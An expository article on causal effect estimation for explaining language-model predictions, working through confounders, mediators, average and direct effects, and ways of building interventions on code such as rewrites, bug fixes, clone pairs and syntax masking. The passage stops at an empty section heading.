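# Causal effect estimation for explaining the predictions of language models

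## Why a correlation does not explain a prediction

Causal effect estimation explains a language model's prediction by changing one property of the input, holding the rest fixed, and measuring how much the prediction changes. The property might be whether code contains a bug, or whether a restaurant review praises the food. The methods come from statistics and from the life and social sciences, where researchers have long used them to separate the effect of a drug or policy from the effects of whatever else tends to accompany it.

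*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) motivates the approach with a code-completion model that, in tests, predicts less accurately when the code it is given contains bugs. The bugs may be causing the drop in accuracy. But buggy methods (a method is a named block of code that does one job) may also be longer than working ones, and the model might do badly on long methods whether or not they work. Both explanations fit the correlation, but repairing the code will improve the completions that follow only if the bugs are responsible.

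Two variables can be correlated because either one causes the other, or because something else causes both. The model's accuracy cannot have caused a bug in code that somebody had already written, so we can rule out that direction. We know this only from common knowledge, because a correlation coefficient is symmetric and does not indicate direction. Palacio and colleagues think a common cause is the most likely explanation here, and they name the number of tokens as a candidate.

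### What a language model outputs

The *explained model*, the model whose predictions are under study, outputs probabilities. A generative language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, or fragments of words and code) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A classifier reads a text and assigns a probability to each of a few classes, say 0.7 to positive, 0.2 to neutral and 0.1 to negative. Either kind of probability can be the *outcome*, the quantity whose change the analyst measures. For code, Palacio and colleagues record the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, even if the model gave another token a higher probability.

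Over a longer stretch of text, the usual summary is *cross-entropy*, the average surprisal of the true tokens. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals in base 2 are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the cross-entropy is 2 bits. Lower is better, and a model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would score zero. The formula in Palacio and colleagues sums over the tokens without dividing by their number, so a long method scores worse than a short one even if every token in both has the same surprisal.

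### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The *treatment*, T, is the property that the analyst changes (here, whether the code contains a bug), and the outcome, Y, is the cross-entropy on that code. The arrow T → Y represents the hypothesis that bugs impair prediction. How the analyst should handle other variables depends on where their arrows point.

A *confounder* Z influences both the treatment T and the outcome Y (T ← Z → Y). In the buggy-code case, the suspected confounder is length, since a longer method has more places for a bug and may also be harder to predict. Palacio and colleagues assume that standard measures of code are confounders, including lines of code, the number of loops and string literals, and McCabe's complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Estimating the effect of T requires comparing code with similar values of Z.

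In text, the confounder is often the subject matter. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that judges the sentiment of political commentary. A liberal columnist writing about a conservative politician may well choose harsh adjectives, so the politician's name and the adjectives appear together. An analyst who looks only at correlations might see that the name goes with negative predictions and conclude that the classifier is politically biased, even though the adjectives alone caused those predictions.

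A *mediator* lies on the path from treatment to outcome (T → M → Y). In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of synthetic job applications in which an applicant's gender affects the hiring label only through mediators such as education and work experience. Comparing men and women who match on all of these mediators would hide the effect completely, because the comparison holds fixed every variable through which gender affects the label.

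It is easy to mistake a mediator for a confounder. If repairing a bug adds a check for missing values, the repair makes the method longer, so length is a mediator and may or may not also be a confounder. A table of bugs, lengths and scores is not enough to determine which, and it also takes knowledge of how the code came about.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect (T → K ← Y). It does no harm if ignored, but selecting data based on it can create a correlation between T and Y where there was none. Suppose that bugs have no effect on the model's predictions, that half of all code snippets contain a bug, and that the model predicts badly on half of the buggy snippets and half of the bug-free ones. A curator then builds a test set of hard cases by keeping every snippet that has a bug or that the model predicts badly on. The model predicts badly on every bug-free snippet in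 this set but only half of the buggy ones, so within the set, buggy code looks easier for the model than correct code.

### Setting a value and observing one

A *structural causal model* (SCM) formalizes such a drawing as a directed graph without cycles and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. In the buggy-code example, length is Z = f(U₁), the presence of a bug is T = g(Z, U₂), and cross-entropy is Y = h(T, Z, U₃). The noise terms U represent everything the modeller left out.

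The *do-operator*, written do(T = t), represents setting T to the value t from outside. It replaces the equation for T with the constant t and removes every arrow into T from the graph. This is usually called graph surgery. Setting T to "no bug" removes the arrow from length to bugs but keeps the arrows from length and bugs to the outcome.

Suppose that 80 of 100 buggy snippets are long, but only 20 of 100 correct ones are. Suppose also that the model's cross-entropy is 3 bits on any long snippet and 1 bit on any short one, whether or not it has a bug. The buggy snippets then average 2.6 bits and the correct ones 1.4. If we made all 200 snippets buggy without changing their length, the average would be 2 bits, because half of them are long. If we made them all correct instead, the average would still be 2 bits. So p(Y | T), the distribution of the outcome among snippets that happen to have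 a given value of T, differs between buggy and correct code, while p(Y | do(T)), the *interventional distribution*, is the same for both.

The calculation assumed that length was the only confounder. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, works through the same three-variable graph and notes that its assumptions have no testable implications, which means that any data on the three variables would fit the graph. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the arrows are correct and that no fourth variable affects both T and Y.

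### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Applied to a code model, they look like this:

| Level | Activity | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Is cross-entropy higher on the buggy code in this dataset? |
| Intervention | Doing | If none of the code had bugs, how would average cross-entropy change? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | The model gave the right token a probability of 0.1 after this buggy method. What would it have given had this same method been correct? |

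A question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one. In one of Pearl's examples, sales records are not enough to predict what would happen if a shop doubled a price, because customers may react differently than they did to earlier rises. A randomised trial can answer that kind of question, but it cannot show how a particular patient who took a drug would have fared without it. A theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* states that, in general, data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined, so collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

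According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions typically look forward, while counterfactual ones look back at something that has already happened. The two are easy to confuse. It is an interventional question to ask how the model would do on code in general if code had no bugs. If we ask instead how it would have done on the snippets that had bugs if they had been correct, the question is counterfactual by the definition in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), because it concerns the outcome under one treatment among units that received another. Palacio and colleagues place their work mainly at the first two levels, although they call their treatments "counterfactual interventions". Researchers who study prose more often aim at the third level and try to estimate what the model would have predicted for a particular review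 or application if one thing about it had been different.

### The missing text

Anyone with access to a language model can run it on one input and then, from the same starting state, on another, and read off the probabilities each time. In medicine, nobody can give a patient a drug, watch what happens, then rewind and withhold it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, compare running the model this way to a randomised experiment, because the causal system under study is the predictor itself.

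The analyst has only one of the two texts needed for a causal comparison. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, point out that although a neural network is deterministic and open to inspection, the fundamental problem of causal inference still arises one step earlier, with the text. If a diner who liked the food wrote a review, the review the same diner would have written after a bad meal that evening does not exist. Someone has to write it, generate it or find a stand-in. Toker and colleagues call the changed text the *textual counterfactual* and the explained model's output on it the *prediction counterfactual*. Getting the prediction takes one run of the model, so nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the text.

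*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) observes that a fixed classifier depends on concepts only through its input. The analyst can run the classifier on any input, but the step from concepts to input is whatever process in the world produced the data. If the analyst replaces one token with another, the change in the output is the effect of that replacement, with no confounding. Confounding arises when the treatment is a property such as topic, tone or the presence of a bug, because these properties occur together in the texts that people write. Changing one property may also change others. For example, whether an opinion piece's topics and adjectives should change when it is made to be about a different politician depends on which causal relationships the analyst assumes.

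### What attribution and probing leave open

*Feature attribution* scores each token's relevance to one prediction, for instance by deleting the token and measuring how the output changes, or by computing how steeply the output changes with the token's internal encoding. Calderon and Reichart (2024) warn in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that a score for every token of a long text can overwhelm the reader. A deeper problem is that a concept is seldom confined to a single token. Feder and colleagues note in *CausaLM* that if a politician's name is deleted from an article, a classifier will probably still identify the politician from the remaining text, so the name's score can understate the politician's effect on the prediction.

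Some attribution methods are more than correlational. Deleting a token, for example, is an intervention on that token. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) grant in *CEBaB* that one gradient-based method, Integrated Gradients, has a natural causal interpretation, but they argue that such results remain hard to connect with real-world concepts that do not reduce to simple properties of the input.

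In *probing*, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the explained model's internal representations. If this works, the model encodes the property, but Calderon and Reichart caution that it may not use it. For example, a classifier could accurately detect from a code model's representations whether a method has a bug, even if the model never uses that information to predict the next token.

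Goyal and colleagues built a small experiment in which a correlational method gives the wrong answer. They trained an image classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Then they flipped the colour of each test bar and left the rest of the image alone. The predictions stayed the same, so colour had no effect. The correlational method, TCAV, finds a direction for a concept in the model's internal representations and measures how the output responds to movement along it. It still gave colour a score of 1.0. The researchers suspect that the strong correlation between colour and class caused the error.

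A model sometimes does use such a correlation. The survey by Feder and colleagues describes a classifier that learns to diagnose patients from the records of several hospitals, which differ in writing style and in how common the illness is. The classifier learns to give weight to formatting markers, so formatting affects its predictions even though it has no bearing on anyone's health. A feature that is only spuriously correlated with an outcome in the world may therefore affect the model's predictions, or it may have no effect, as with the bars. The training data can look equally skewed in both cases, so the analyst has to change the input to find out which is true.

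### From image classifiers to code models

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues introduced the causal concept effect for image classifiers, defined as the average change in the output when an intervention changes a concept from absent to present. Feder and colleagues extended the idea to text in 2020 with CausaLM, which alters the model's internal representation of a text instead of the text itself. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues released CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect of the meal, so that researchers could check explanation methods against measured changes in prediction. In 2023, Palacio and colleagues applied causal estimation to models of code with do_code, a procedure that starts with drawing the causal graph and ends with trying to refute the estimate. LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, generates each text and its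 counterfactual from a structural causal model that the researchers specified.

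## The effects being estimated

The effect of a property on a prediction can be an average over a population of texts, an average over a subgroup, or a difference for a single text. These quantities often differ, even for the same model and property. To illustrate, we can vary the earlier example of long and short code. The mix of methods is the same, but a bug now adds 0.2 bits to the loss on a long method and still adds nothing on a short one. The loss is the explained model's cross-entropy per token.

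| | Short methods | Long methods |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if correct | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Loss if buggy | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Share of correct methods | 80% | 20% |
| Share of buggy methods | 20% | 80% |
| Share of all methods | 50% | 50% |

### The adjustment formula

The buggy methods have an average loss of 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.96 bits, and the correct ones have an average loss of 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.20 bits. The observed gap is 0.76 bits. This gap cannot be the effect of bugs, since no bug in the dataset adds more than 0.2 bits.

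Palacio and colleagues set two formulas side by side. Among methods that happen to have the treatment value t, the outcome has the distribution

p(y | t) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z | t).

If somebody set every method to t, the distribution would be

p(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z).

This last equation is the *adjustment formula*. The sums run over the values z of the confounder, here short and long. Both formulas use the same losses within each length, but the observational formula weights each length by its share among methods with treatment t, while the adjustment formula uses its share among all methods. Replacing p(z | t) with p(z) corresponds to removing the arrow from length to bugs.

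With the new weights, the average loss would be 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.60 if every method were buggy, and 1.50 if every method were correct. The difference is the *average treatment effect*:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)] = 0.10 bits,

where E stands for the mean and T = 1 means that the method has a bug. Palacio and colleagues code buggy as 0 and fixed as 1, so in their notation the same effect would be −0.10. The sign of a published ATE means nothing until the reader has checked the coding.

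The formula gives the right answer only if Z contains enough variables to remove all confounding, a condition usually called *ignorability*. Every method has two potential outcomes, its loss with the bug and its loss without, and within each value of Z these must be independent of whether the method actually has a bug. Palacio and colleagues explain the condition this way in words, but in symbols they write that Y is independent of Z given T. That would be false in the example, where long methods have a higher loss than short ones whether or not they have bugs.

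### Subgroups and single methods

The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the same difference within a subgroup:

CATE(z) = E[Y | do(T = 1), Z = z] − E[Y | do(T = 0), Z = z].

The effect is 0 for short methods and 0.20 for long ones. The ATE of 0.10 is the average of the two, weighted by how common each length is, and no method in the dataset has an effect of that size.

Because the ATE is a weighted average, it changes with the mix of texts even if the model stays the same. In a codebase where 90% of the methods were long, it would be 0.18. The mix also differs within one dataset, between the methods that have bugs and those that don't. Repairing only the methods that have bugs, without changing their length, would lower their average loss by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 bits. Adding bugs to the correct methods would raise their average loss by only 0.04 bits. Bugs therefore account for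 0.16 bits of the observed gap of 0.76. The other 0.60 bits would remain after the repair, because more of the methods that had bugs are long.

The *individual effect* is the difference between the two potential outcomes of a single method. Individual effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose that for another model a bug adds 0.2 bits to the loss on long methods but removes 0.2 bits on short ones, perhaps because the line missing from a short method is unusual and the model would have predicted it badly. If long and short methods are equally common, the ATE is zero even though every bug changes the loss.

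Splitting the methods by length would reveal this, but effects can also cancel within a subgroup. In the original example, the CATE for short methods could be zero because bugs added 0.3 bits on half of them and removed 0.3 bits on the rest. To conclude that a model ignores a property, we therefore need individual effects close to zero, not just a zero average.

### When the treatment is a concept

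For a concept such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, Goyal and colleagues define the *causal concept effect* as

CaCE = E_g[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(X) | do(C = 0)],

and they note that it is simply the ATE of the concept on the classifier's output. Here X is the input, f(X) is the output of the explained model, and g is the process that turns concepts into inputs. The subscript is there because a different process can give a different effect for the same classifier. If the concept has more than two values, the analyst has to say which value replaces which.

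The *individual causal concept effect* concerns one text. Abraham and colleagues write it as

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x),

where x is the actual review and u is the state of affairs behind it, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. They chose it as their main quantity because they think the most practical question is why a model gave a certain output for an actual input. The formula still contains a mean, since the same evening could lead to reviews with different wording.

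Toker and colleagues remove that source of variation by keeping every noise term the same and having the language model that writes their texts choose its tokens deterministically. Only one changed text is then possible, and the effect is the output of the model being explained on that text minus its output on the original. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) conditions on the text x instead of on u, which is closer to what an analyst usually has. But many different evenings could have produced the same review, so this definition averages over more possibilities.

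For a classifier, the effect is a list of numbers, one for each class. If a change in the food moves the probabilities of positive, neutral and negative from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the effect is −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4. Because the entries always sum to zero, reducing them to a single score for the whole concept requires another step, often taking absolute values.

Whether opposite effects cancel depends on when the analyst takes the absolute value. Abraham and colleagues define an *absolute causal concept effect* that averages over texts before dropping the sign. This stops the change from good food to bad from cancelling the change from bad to good, but opposite effects on different reviews still cancel. For their sensitivity score, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes for each text before averaging, so nothing cancels. However, such a score can never be negative,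 and any incidental difference in wording between two versions of a text raises it, so a small positive score may reflect only these differences.

### Units, comparisons and populations

An effect is a difference between two outcomes, so it has the same units as the outcome. If the outcome is a probability, the effect is a change in probability. If the outcome is cross-entropy, the effect is in bits, and the analyst also has to say whether it is per token. Palacio and colleagues sum over tokens, so an effect of 0.2 bits per token would become 40 bits for a method of 200 tokens.

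The choice of scale can change even the relative importance of two concepts. Abraham and colleagues had people rate restaurant reviews before and after an edit. On a five-star scale, the rating rose by an average of 1.84 when the food went from bad to good, and by 0.72 when the noise level did. On a two-value scale (negative or positive), the effects were 0.77 and 0.08. Food therefore mattered about two and a half times as much as noise on the first scale and nearly ten times as much on the second. The choice of scale can distort effects on a classifier's predictions in the same way.

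An effect also depends on what the treatment replaces. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict the star rating, and then measured how its predictions changed:

| Change in what the review says about the food | Average change in predicted stars |
|---|---|
| Negative to positive | +1.90 |
| Negative to no mention | +1.00 |
| Positive to no mention | −0.82 |

Removing praise for the food lowers a review's rating by 0.82 stars, and replacing the praise with a complaint lowers it by 1.90. Either difference could be called "the effect of praising the food". The same ambiguity arises with code, where an analyst might compare a buggy method with a repaired version or with a version that has a different bug.

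Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask what a researcher can claim from an intervention. They write about interventions on a model's internal activations, but the argument also applies to changes to the input. If overwriting some activations changes how often a model refuses requests, the researcher can claim that this intervention changes refusals under the tested conditions. The result does not establish that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist on new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals).

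In the code example, the ATE of 0.10 is likewise specific to a population in which half the methods are long. The figure of 0.18 for the other codebase assumed that a bug in a long method has the same effect there, which the original data cannot confirm. An effect also doesn't show that the property was necessary for the outcome, since a long method has a loss of 2.0 even without a bug.

Joshi and colleagues hold claims about a single prompt to a higher standard because such claims require a structural model that specifies what stays the same. This requirement is fairly easy to meet for a literal edit to the input, but for a change to a concept, somebody has to decide which other properties of the text would have changed with it.

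### Total and direct effects

The *total effect* of a treatment is the difference that the ATE averages. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) explains that this effect captures every causal path from treatment to outcome. An *indirect effect* goes through a mediator, while a *direct effect* bypasses it. For example, length is a mediator when a repair makes a method longer.

Suppose the loss on a short buggy method is 1.0 bits, and the repair needs so many extra lines that the method becomes long and the loss rises to 2.0. The total effect of the repair is an increase of 1.0 bits, even though the code now works. To find the direct effect, the analyst has to leave the length unchanged. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), definitions of a direct effect differ over what "remained unchanged" means.

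A *controlled direct effect* sets the mediator to one chosen value in both versions. The repair changes the loss by 0 if both are short and by −0.2 if both are long. A *natural direct effect* leaves the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. This method would have stayed short, so its natural direct effect is 0.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) also gives Pearl's definition of the *natural indirect effect*, which holds the treatment fixed and changes the mediator. The bug stays, but the method gets the length it would have had after the repair, and the loss rises by 1.2, from 1.0 to 2.2. The natural direct and indirect effects sum to 1.2, while the total effect is 1.0, because the effect of a bug depends on length. When the treatment and the mediator interact in this way, an analyst cannot treat the two effects as shares of the total.

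Gat and colleagues apply this distinction to prompts that ask a language model to rewrite a text. The prompt should always tell the model to keep the confounders the same, but should tell it to keep the mediators the same only if the analyst wants the direct effect. Which effect the analyst wants depends on the question. In the job applications that Toker and colleagues generated, gender influences education and work experience. An analyst who asks whether a screening model scores a woman differently from a man with the same record wants the direct effect, and should hold these mediators fixed. The total effect is how the score would have differed if the applicant had been a man from the start, with whatever education and experience would have followed.

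*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measured both kinds of effect on language models that answer arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The two numbers should affect the model's answer only through the true result, 25, which is therefore a mediator. But they might also affect the answer directly, for instance because some numbers are more frequent in the training data.

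For the total effect, the researchers replaced the numbers freely. For the direct effect, they used only replacements with the same result, such as 10 and 15. A model that always added correctly would have a direct effect of zero and a large total effect. One of their outcome measures counts how often the model's top answer changes, so opposite changes cannot cancel out. Among the models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), the larger ones tended to respond more to changes in the true result, but they were not necessarily less affected by replacements that left it the same.

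### Edits, concepts and model settings

Joshi and colleagues distinguish the quantity that a paper's wording implies from the quantity that its method identifies. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the method supported. They inferred the strength of each claim largely from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which may just be conventions of the field, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false results. Papers on explaining predictions often describe the treatment loosely.

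The narrowest treatment is a particular edit. The analyst can measure its effect without any assumptions about how the text arose, but the result includes the effect of everything the edit changed. For example, Stolfo and colleagues could not turn an addition problem into a subtraction problem without also changing some of the wording. They measured the effect of changing both the operation and the wording, and compared it with the effect of changing only the wording.

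A broader treatment changes a concept in the world that produced the text. Goyal and colleagues' formula covers both this treatment and the narrower one, depending on the choice of g. For a classifier of street scenes, g might be a program that pastes the same picture of a car into every image, or it might be everything that determines where cars appear in real streets. In their structural model, the concepts do not influence one another, so setting one leaves the others unchanged, and its total effect equals its direct effect.

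In Toker and colleagues' models, concepts influence one another. One of their datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, and in one pair of interviews the nurse changes from male to female. Gender influences department in the structural model, so the nurse also moves from psychiatry to intensive care. Someone editing the interview by hand would probably have left the department unchanged. Abraham and colleagues told the people who edited reviews for them to keep everything else constant, which brings those edits closer to a direct effect.

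Toker and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with human edits assesses only how well a method mimics human editing, not causal effects. This is too strong, since an edit does cause the change in the prediction that follows it. But they are right that the effect of the edit need not equal the effect of the concept, especially if the concept has mediators. Their own figures are also relative to a world they specified, which they acknowledge does not mirror the real one.

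A setting of the model, such as its number of layers, is a different kind of treatment. Palacio and colleagues estimate the effects of layers and units (the width of a layer) alongside those of bugs and comments, but acknowledge that the settings are not changes to the data. To estimate the effect of a bug, the analyst varies the code given to one model, whereas estimating the effect of the number of layers involves comparing separately trained models, which can be given the same code.

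When the treatment is a model's number of layers, the relevant population is possible training runs. Palacio and colleagues list three GPT-2 models, with 6, 12 and 24 layers. Testing them on thousands of code methods can show precisely how these three models differ, but not whether models from other training runs would differ in the same way. The length of a test method cannot influence how many layers a researcher gives a model, so adjusting for length does not remove any confounding from this comparison. Even a perfect estimate would explain why one model predicts better than another, but not what in a piece of code led either model to its prediction.

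## Constructing interventions on code

To measure how a property of code affects a model's predictions, an analyst needs the same code with and without that property. This is easier with code than with prose, because software can check much of what an edit has changed. A parser turns code into a *syntax tree*, whose nodes represent grammatical units such as loops, calls and names. If the edited code no longer parses, the analyst can discard it. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, which helps to show whether an edit has changed what the code does.

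This Python function adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total
```

An analyst could rename a variable, insert a line that does nothing, or introduce a bug. Each edit also changes things that the analyst may have wanted to leave alone:

| Edit | Behaviour | Length | Tokenisation | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
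| Rename `total` to `ttl` on all three lines | Same | Six characters shorter | The new name may split into different fragments | A rarer, less informative name |
| Insert `spare = 42` before the loop | Same | One line longer | Several extra tokens | Programmers seldom keep unused variables |
| Change `total += price` to `total = price` | Returns the last price | One character shorter | A different operator | An odd line for a function with this name |

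All three versions parse. A test that expects 5 for the list [2, 3] passes after the first two edits and fails after the third, which returns 3. A test on a list with one price would miss the bug, because the last price is then also the total. Passing tests therefore do not guarantee that an edit preserved the program's behaviour.

Parsers and test suites don't detect changes in tokenisation or familiarity. A compiler splits `x+1` and `x + 1` into the same three units, but a language model's tokenizer splits code into *subwords*, fragments that it learned from how often characters occur together. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives an example in which the Llama-3 tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into "sorted", "L" and "st", but `sorted_lst` into "sorted" and "_lst".

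### Rewrites that preserve behaviour

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning et al., 2025) reviews 45 papers that test models with behaviour-preserving rewrites. *Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between outputs when nobody knows the correct output. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x. Similarly, a model that looks for security flaws should give the same answer after somebody renames a variable, inserts dead code, reorders statements or replaces a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop. Reordering is safe only if the statements do not depend on each other. In the function above, moving `total = 0` below the loop would cause a crash.

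Whether the model's output should stay the same depends on the task. Asgari and colleagues mention an experiment on inferring the types of variables, in which researchers replaced whole numbers with other whole numbers. This can change what a program computes, but the types stay the same. In next-token prediction, by contrast, renaming `total` to `ttl` leaves the program's behaviour alone but changes some of the tokens that the model has to predict, so the cross-entropy could rise simply because `ttl` is harder to guess.

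Li and colleagues wrote 24 rewrite rules for Java and Python, six for naming styles and 18 for spacing. They applied one rule at a time, wherever it fitted, and asked nine models to fix, summarise or translate the code. Then they used tests to see whether the correctness of each output had changed. Their sensitivity score counts only the samples that a rule altered, because a rule that seldom applied would otherwise have made the models look robust.

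The two versions differ in more than tokenization, although Li and colleagues describe them as "differing only in tokenization". They count about 144 million occurrences of `()` in Java code on GitHub but only 195,000 of `( )`. Inserting the space therefore makes the code less familiar as well as changing its tokens, and Li and colleagues suggest rarity as one reason for the models' sensitivity.

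In another comparison, the models were more sensitive on samples where a rewrite changed the fragments of at least one name than on samples where it changed none. This comes closer to isolating the effect of tokenisation, but the comparison could still be confounded, even though the rewrites were experimental. A program with more names is more likely to fall in the first group, and it may also be harder for the models.

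Asgari and colleagues recommend measuring how natural and readable the rewritten code is, and how much of it compiles. A compile check would catch a botched rename, but only a measure of naturalness would flag the space between the parentheses.

### Mutations that change behaviour

To test whether a model responds to what code does, the analyst has to make an edit that changes the code's behaviour. In *Measuring model alignment for code clone detection using causal interpretation*, Abid, Cai and Jiang (2025) studied models that judge whether two pieces of code are *semantic clones*, meaning they do the same job in different ways. For 280 pairs of Java methods, people marked the parts that made the two methods similar or different. The researchers then deleted marked parts and ran the models again.

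*Interpreting the Gap Between AI and Human Intuition in Code Clone Detection* (2024), a talk on this work, explains how the researchers test a true clone pair. They remove the similarities, which should change the prediction to "not a clone". If the prediction changes, they conclude that the similarities caused the original prediction, and otherwise that confounding factors influenced it.

Both conclusions need more support. Deleting code shortens the methods and may leave fragments that do not compile, which could change the prediction by itself. Deleting an equal amount of code that people had marked as irrelevant would be a useful control. If the original deletion does not change the prediction, the model may be relying on a genuine similarity that nobody marked.

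### Paired corpora

Palacio and colleagues took another approach for their Java experiments and collected code that already came in two versions. They call these collections *testbeds*:

| Testbed | Number of methods | How the two versions differ |
|---|---|---|
| BuggyTB | 64,722 | One has a bug and the other has the fix |
| CommentsTB | 6,664 | One has comments and the other does not |
| BigClone2TB | 666 | Type II clones: names, literals, types, layout or comments |
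| BigClone3TB | 8,097 | Type III clones: larger differences, such as added or altered statements |

They stress that the code has a natural distribution and that nobody designed it to fool a model. This makes unfamiliar code less of a concern than with automatic rewrites, but the analyst has less control over what changes. If a programmer renames a variable while fixing a bug, the estimated effect of the fix will include the effect of the new name.

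Comments add tokens, so a summed cross-entropy goes up even if the comments make the code itself easier to predict. To measure how comments affect the prediction of code, the analyst should sum the cross-entropy over only the code tokens that both versions share.

Palacio and colleagues also checked whether the two groups in each testbed differed in length. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance between the groups' distributions of subword counts was between 0.04 and 0.07 in all four testbeds. Length can therefore confound the comparison of buggy and fixed code only slightly, however strongly it affects cross-entropy.

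In a pair of clones, neither method is the treated one, and their order is arbitrary. The researchers therefore used the *Levenshtein distance* between the two methods as a continuous treatment. This distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. The outcome was the difference between the two cross-entropies.

Distance is a crude description of an edit. In the example, renaming `total` to `ttl` has a distance of 6 characters, while the bug that breaks the function has a distance of 1. Clones are supposed to do the same job, so a bug like this should not appear among them, but the same distance could still come from a new name, a new comment or a different layout. Length could also confound this comparison, even though it hardly differs between the two groups, because longer methods leave room for more edits. If the outcome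 is signed, swapping the methods in a pair reverses its sign without changing the distance.

### Masking parts of the syntax tree

A *masked language model* fills in hidden tokens using the code on both sides of them. *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?* (Velasco, Palacio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such models are worse at filling in particular kinds of syntax than tokens in general. The earlier study of do_code used the same design on 8,299 Python samples.

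The analyst first picks a type of node, such as comparison operators, and uses a parser to find the tokens that belong to it. The analyst then hides those tokens and has the model fill them in. For the control, the analyst hides the same number of tokens at random positions in the same sample. Velasco and colleagues made 20 random versions of each sample and averaged their scores to reduce the effect of any single draw.

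The outcome is the similarity between the syntax trees of the original code and the completed code. One of the three similarity measures is the *Jaccard index*, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If the original contains a function, a loop, a comparison and a return statement, and the completed version has a call in place of the comparison, the two share three of five items, so the index is 0.6.

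The researchers adjusted for seven possible confounders, including the number of lines, the height of the syntax tree and the number of parsing errors. But if every sample appears under both treatments, none of these variables can influence which treatment a sample receives. The design is then already an experiment, so there is no confounding to adjust for.

More seriously, the two kinds of mask differ in more than syntax. A `for` statement includes the loop body, so masking the whole statement hides a solid block of code, whereas random masks leave many neighbouring tokens visible. Random masks also cover brackets and commas, which are often easy to guess. If the trees are compared only by node type, a wrong variable name does not count as an error, because it is still a name. Masking a random unbroken stretch of the same length would be a closer control for a long node.

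### Separate edits to the parts of a prompt

A request for code often includes an instruction in English, a function header and some examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, edited these parts separately, and treated the function's name as a part of its own because it is both code and English. For each part they made one edit that removes its information and another that is meant to preserve its meaning:

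| Part | Removal | Meaning-preserving edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Delete it | Put "DOCSTRING: " in front |
| Code header | Delete the code but describe the function in words | Insert dead code |
| Function name | Replace it with a standard name | Put "func_" in front |
| Examples | Delete them | Split each equality into "at least" and "at most" |

The outcome is the share of problems for which the generated code passes the tests. Gupta and colleagues call the drop in accuracy after removing a part its total effect, and the drop after a meaning-preserving edit its direct effect. Their derivation of the direct effect begins with the opposite sign, but the published results are drops. Their causal graph has two unobserved mediators, the meaning of the code and the meaning of the English. If an edit changes neither meaning, it can't have affected accuracy through them, so they interpret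 any change in accuracy as a sign that the model has learned something spurious.

This interpretation assumes that the edits preserve meaning, and the edit for examples does not always do so. Replacing "equal to 5" with "at least 5 and at most 5" preserves meaning for numbers, but Python raises an error if a program checks whether one dictionary is less than or equal to another. The size of a direct effect also depends on the edit. A second set of edits, tried on one model and benchmark, lowered accuracy more than the first set did for every part of the prompt.

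The total effects are limited in a different way, because the parts overlap. An informative function name may contain much of the same information as the instruction, and the examples may repeat the name. If either the name or the instruction is enough for the model to write the correct function, removing one at a time would never lower accuracy, and both would appear to have no effect. The analyst would also have to remove both together to discover that the model needs at least one of them.

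### Grouping subwords into readable categories

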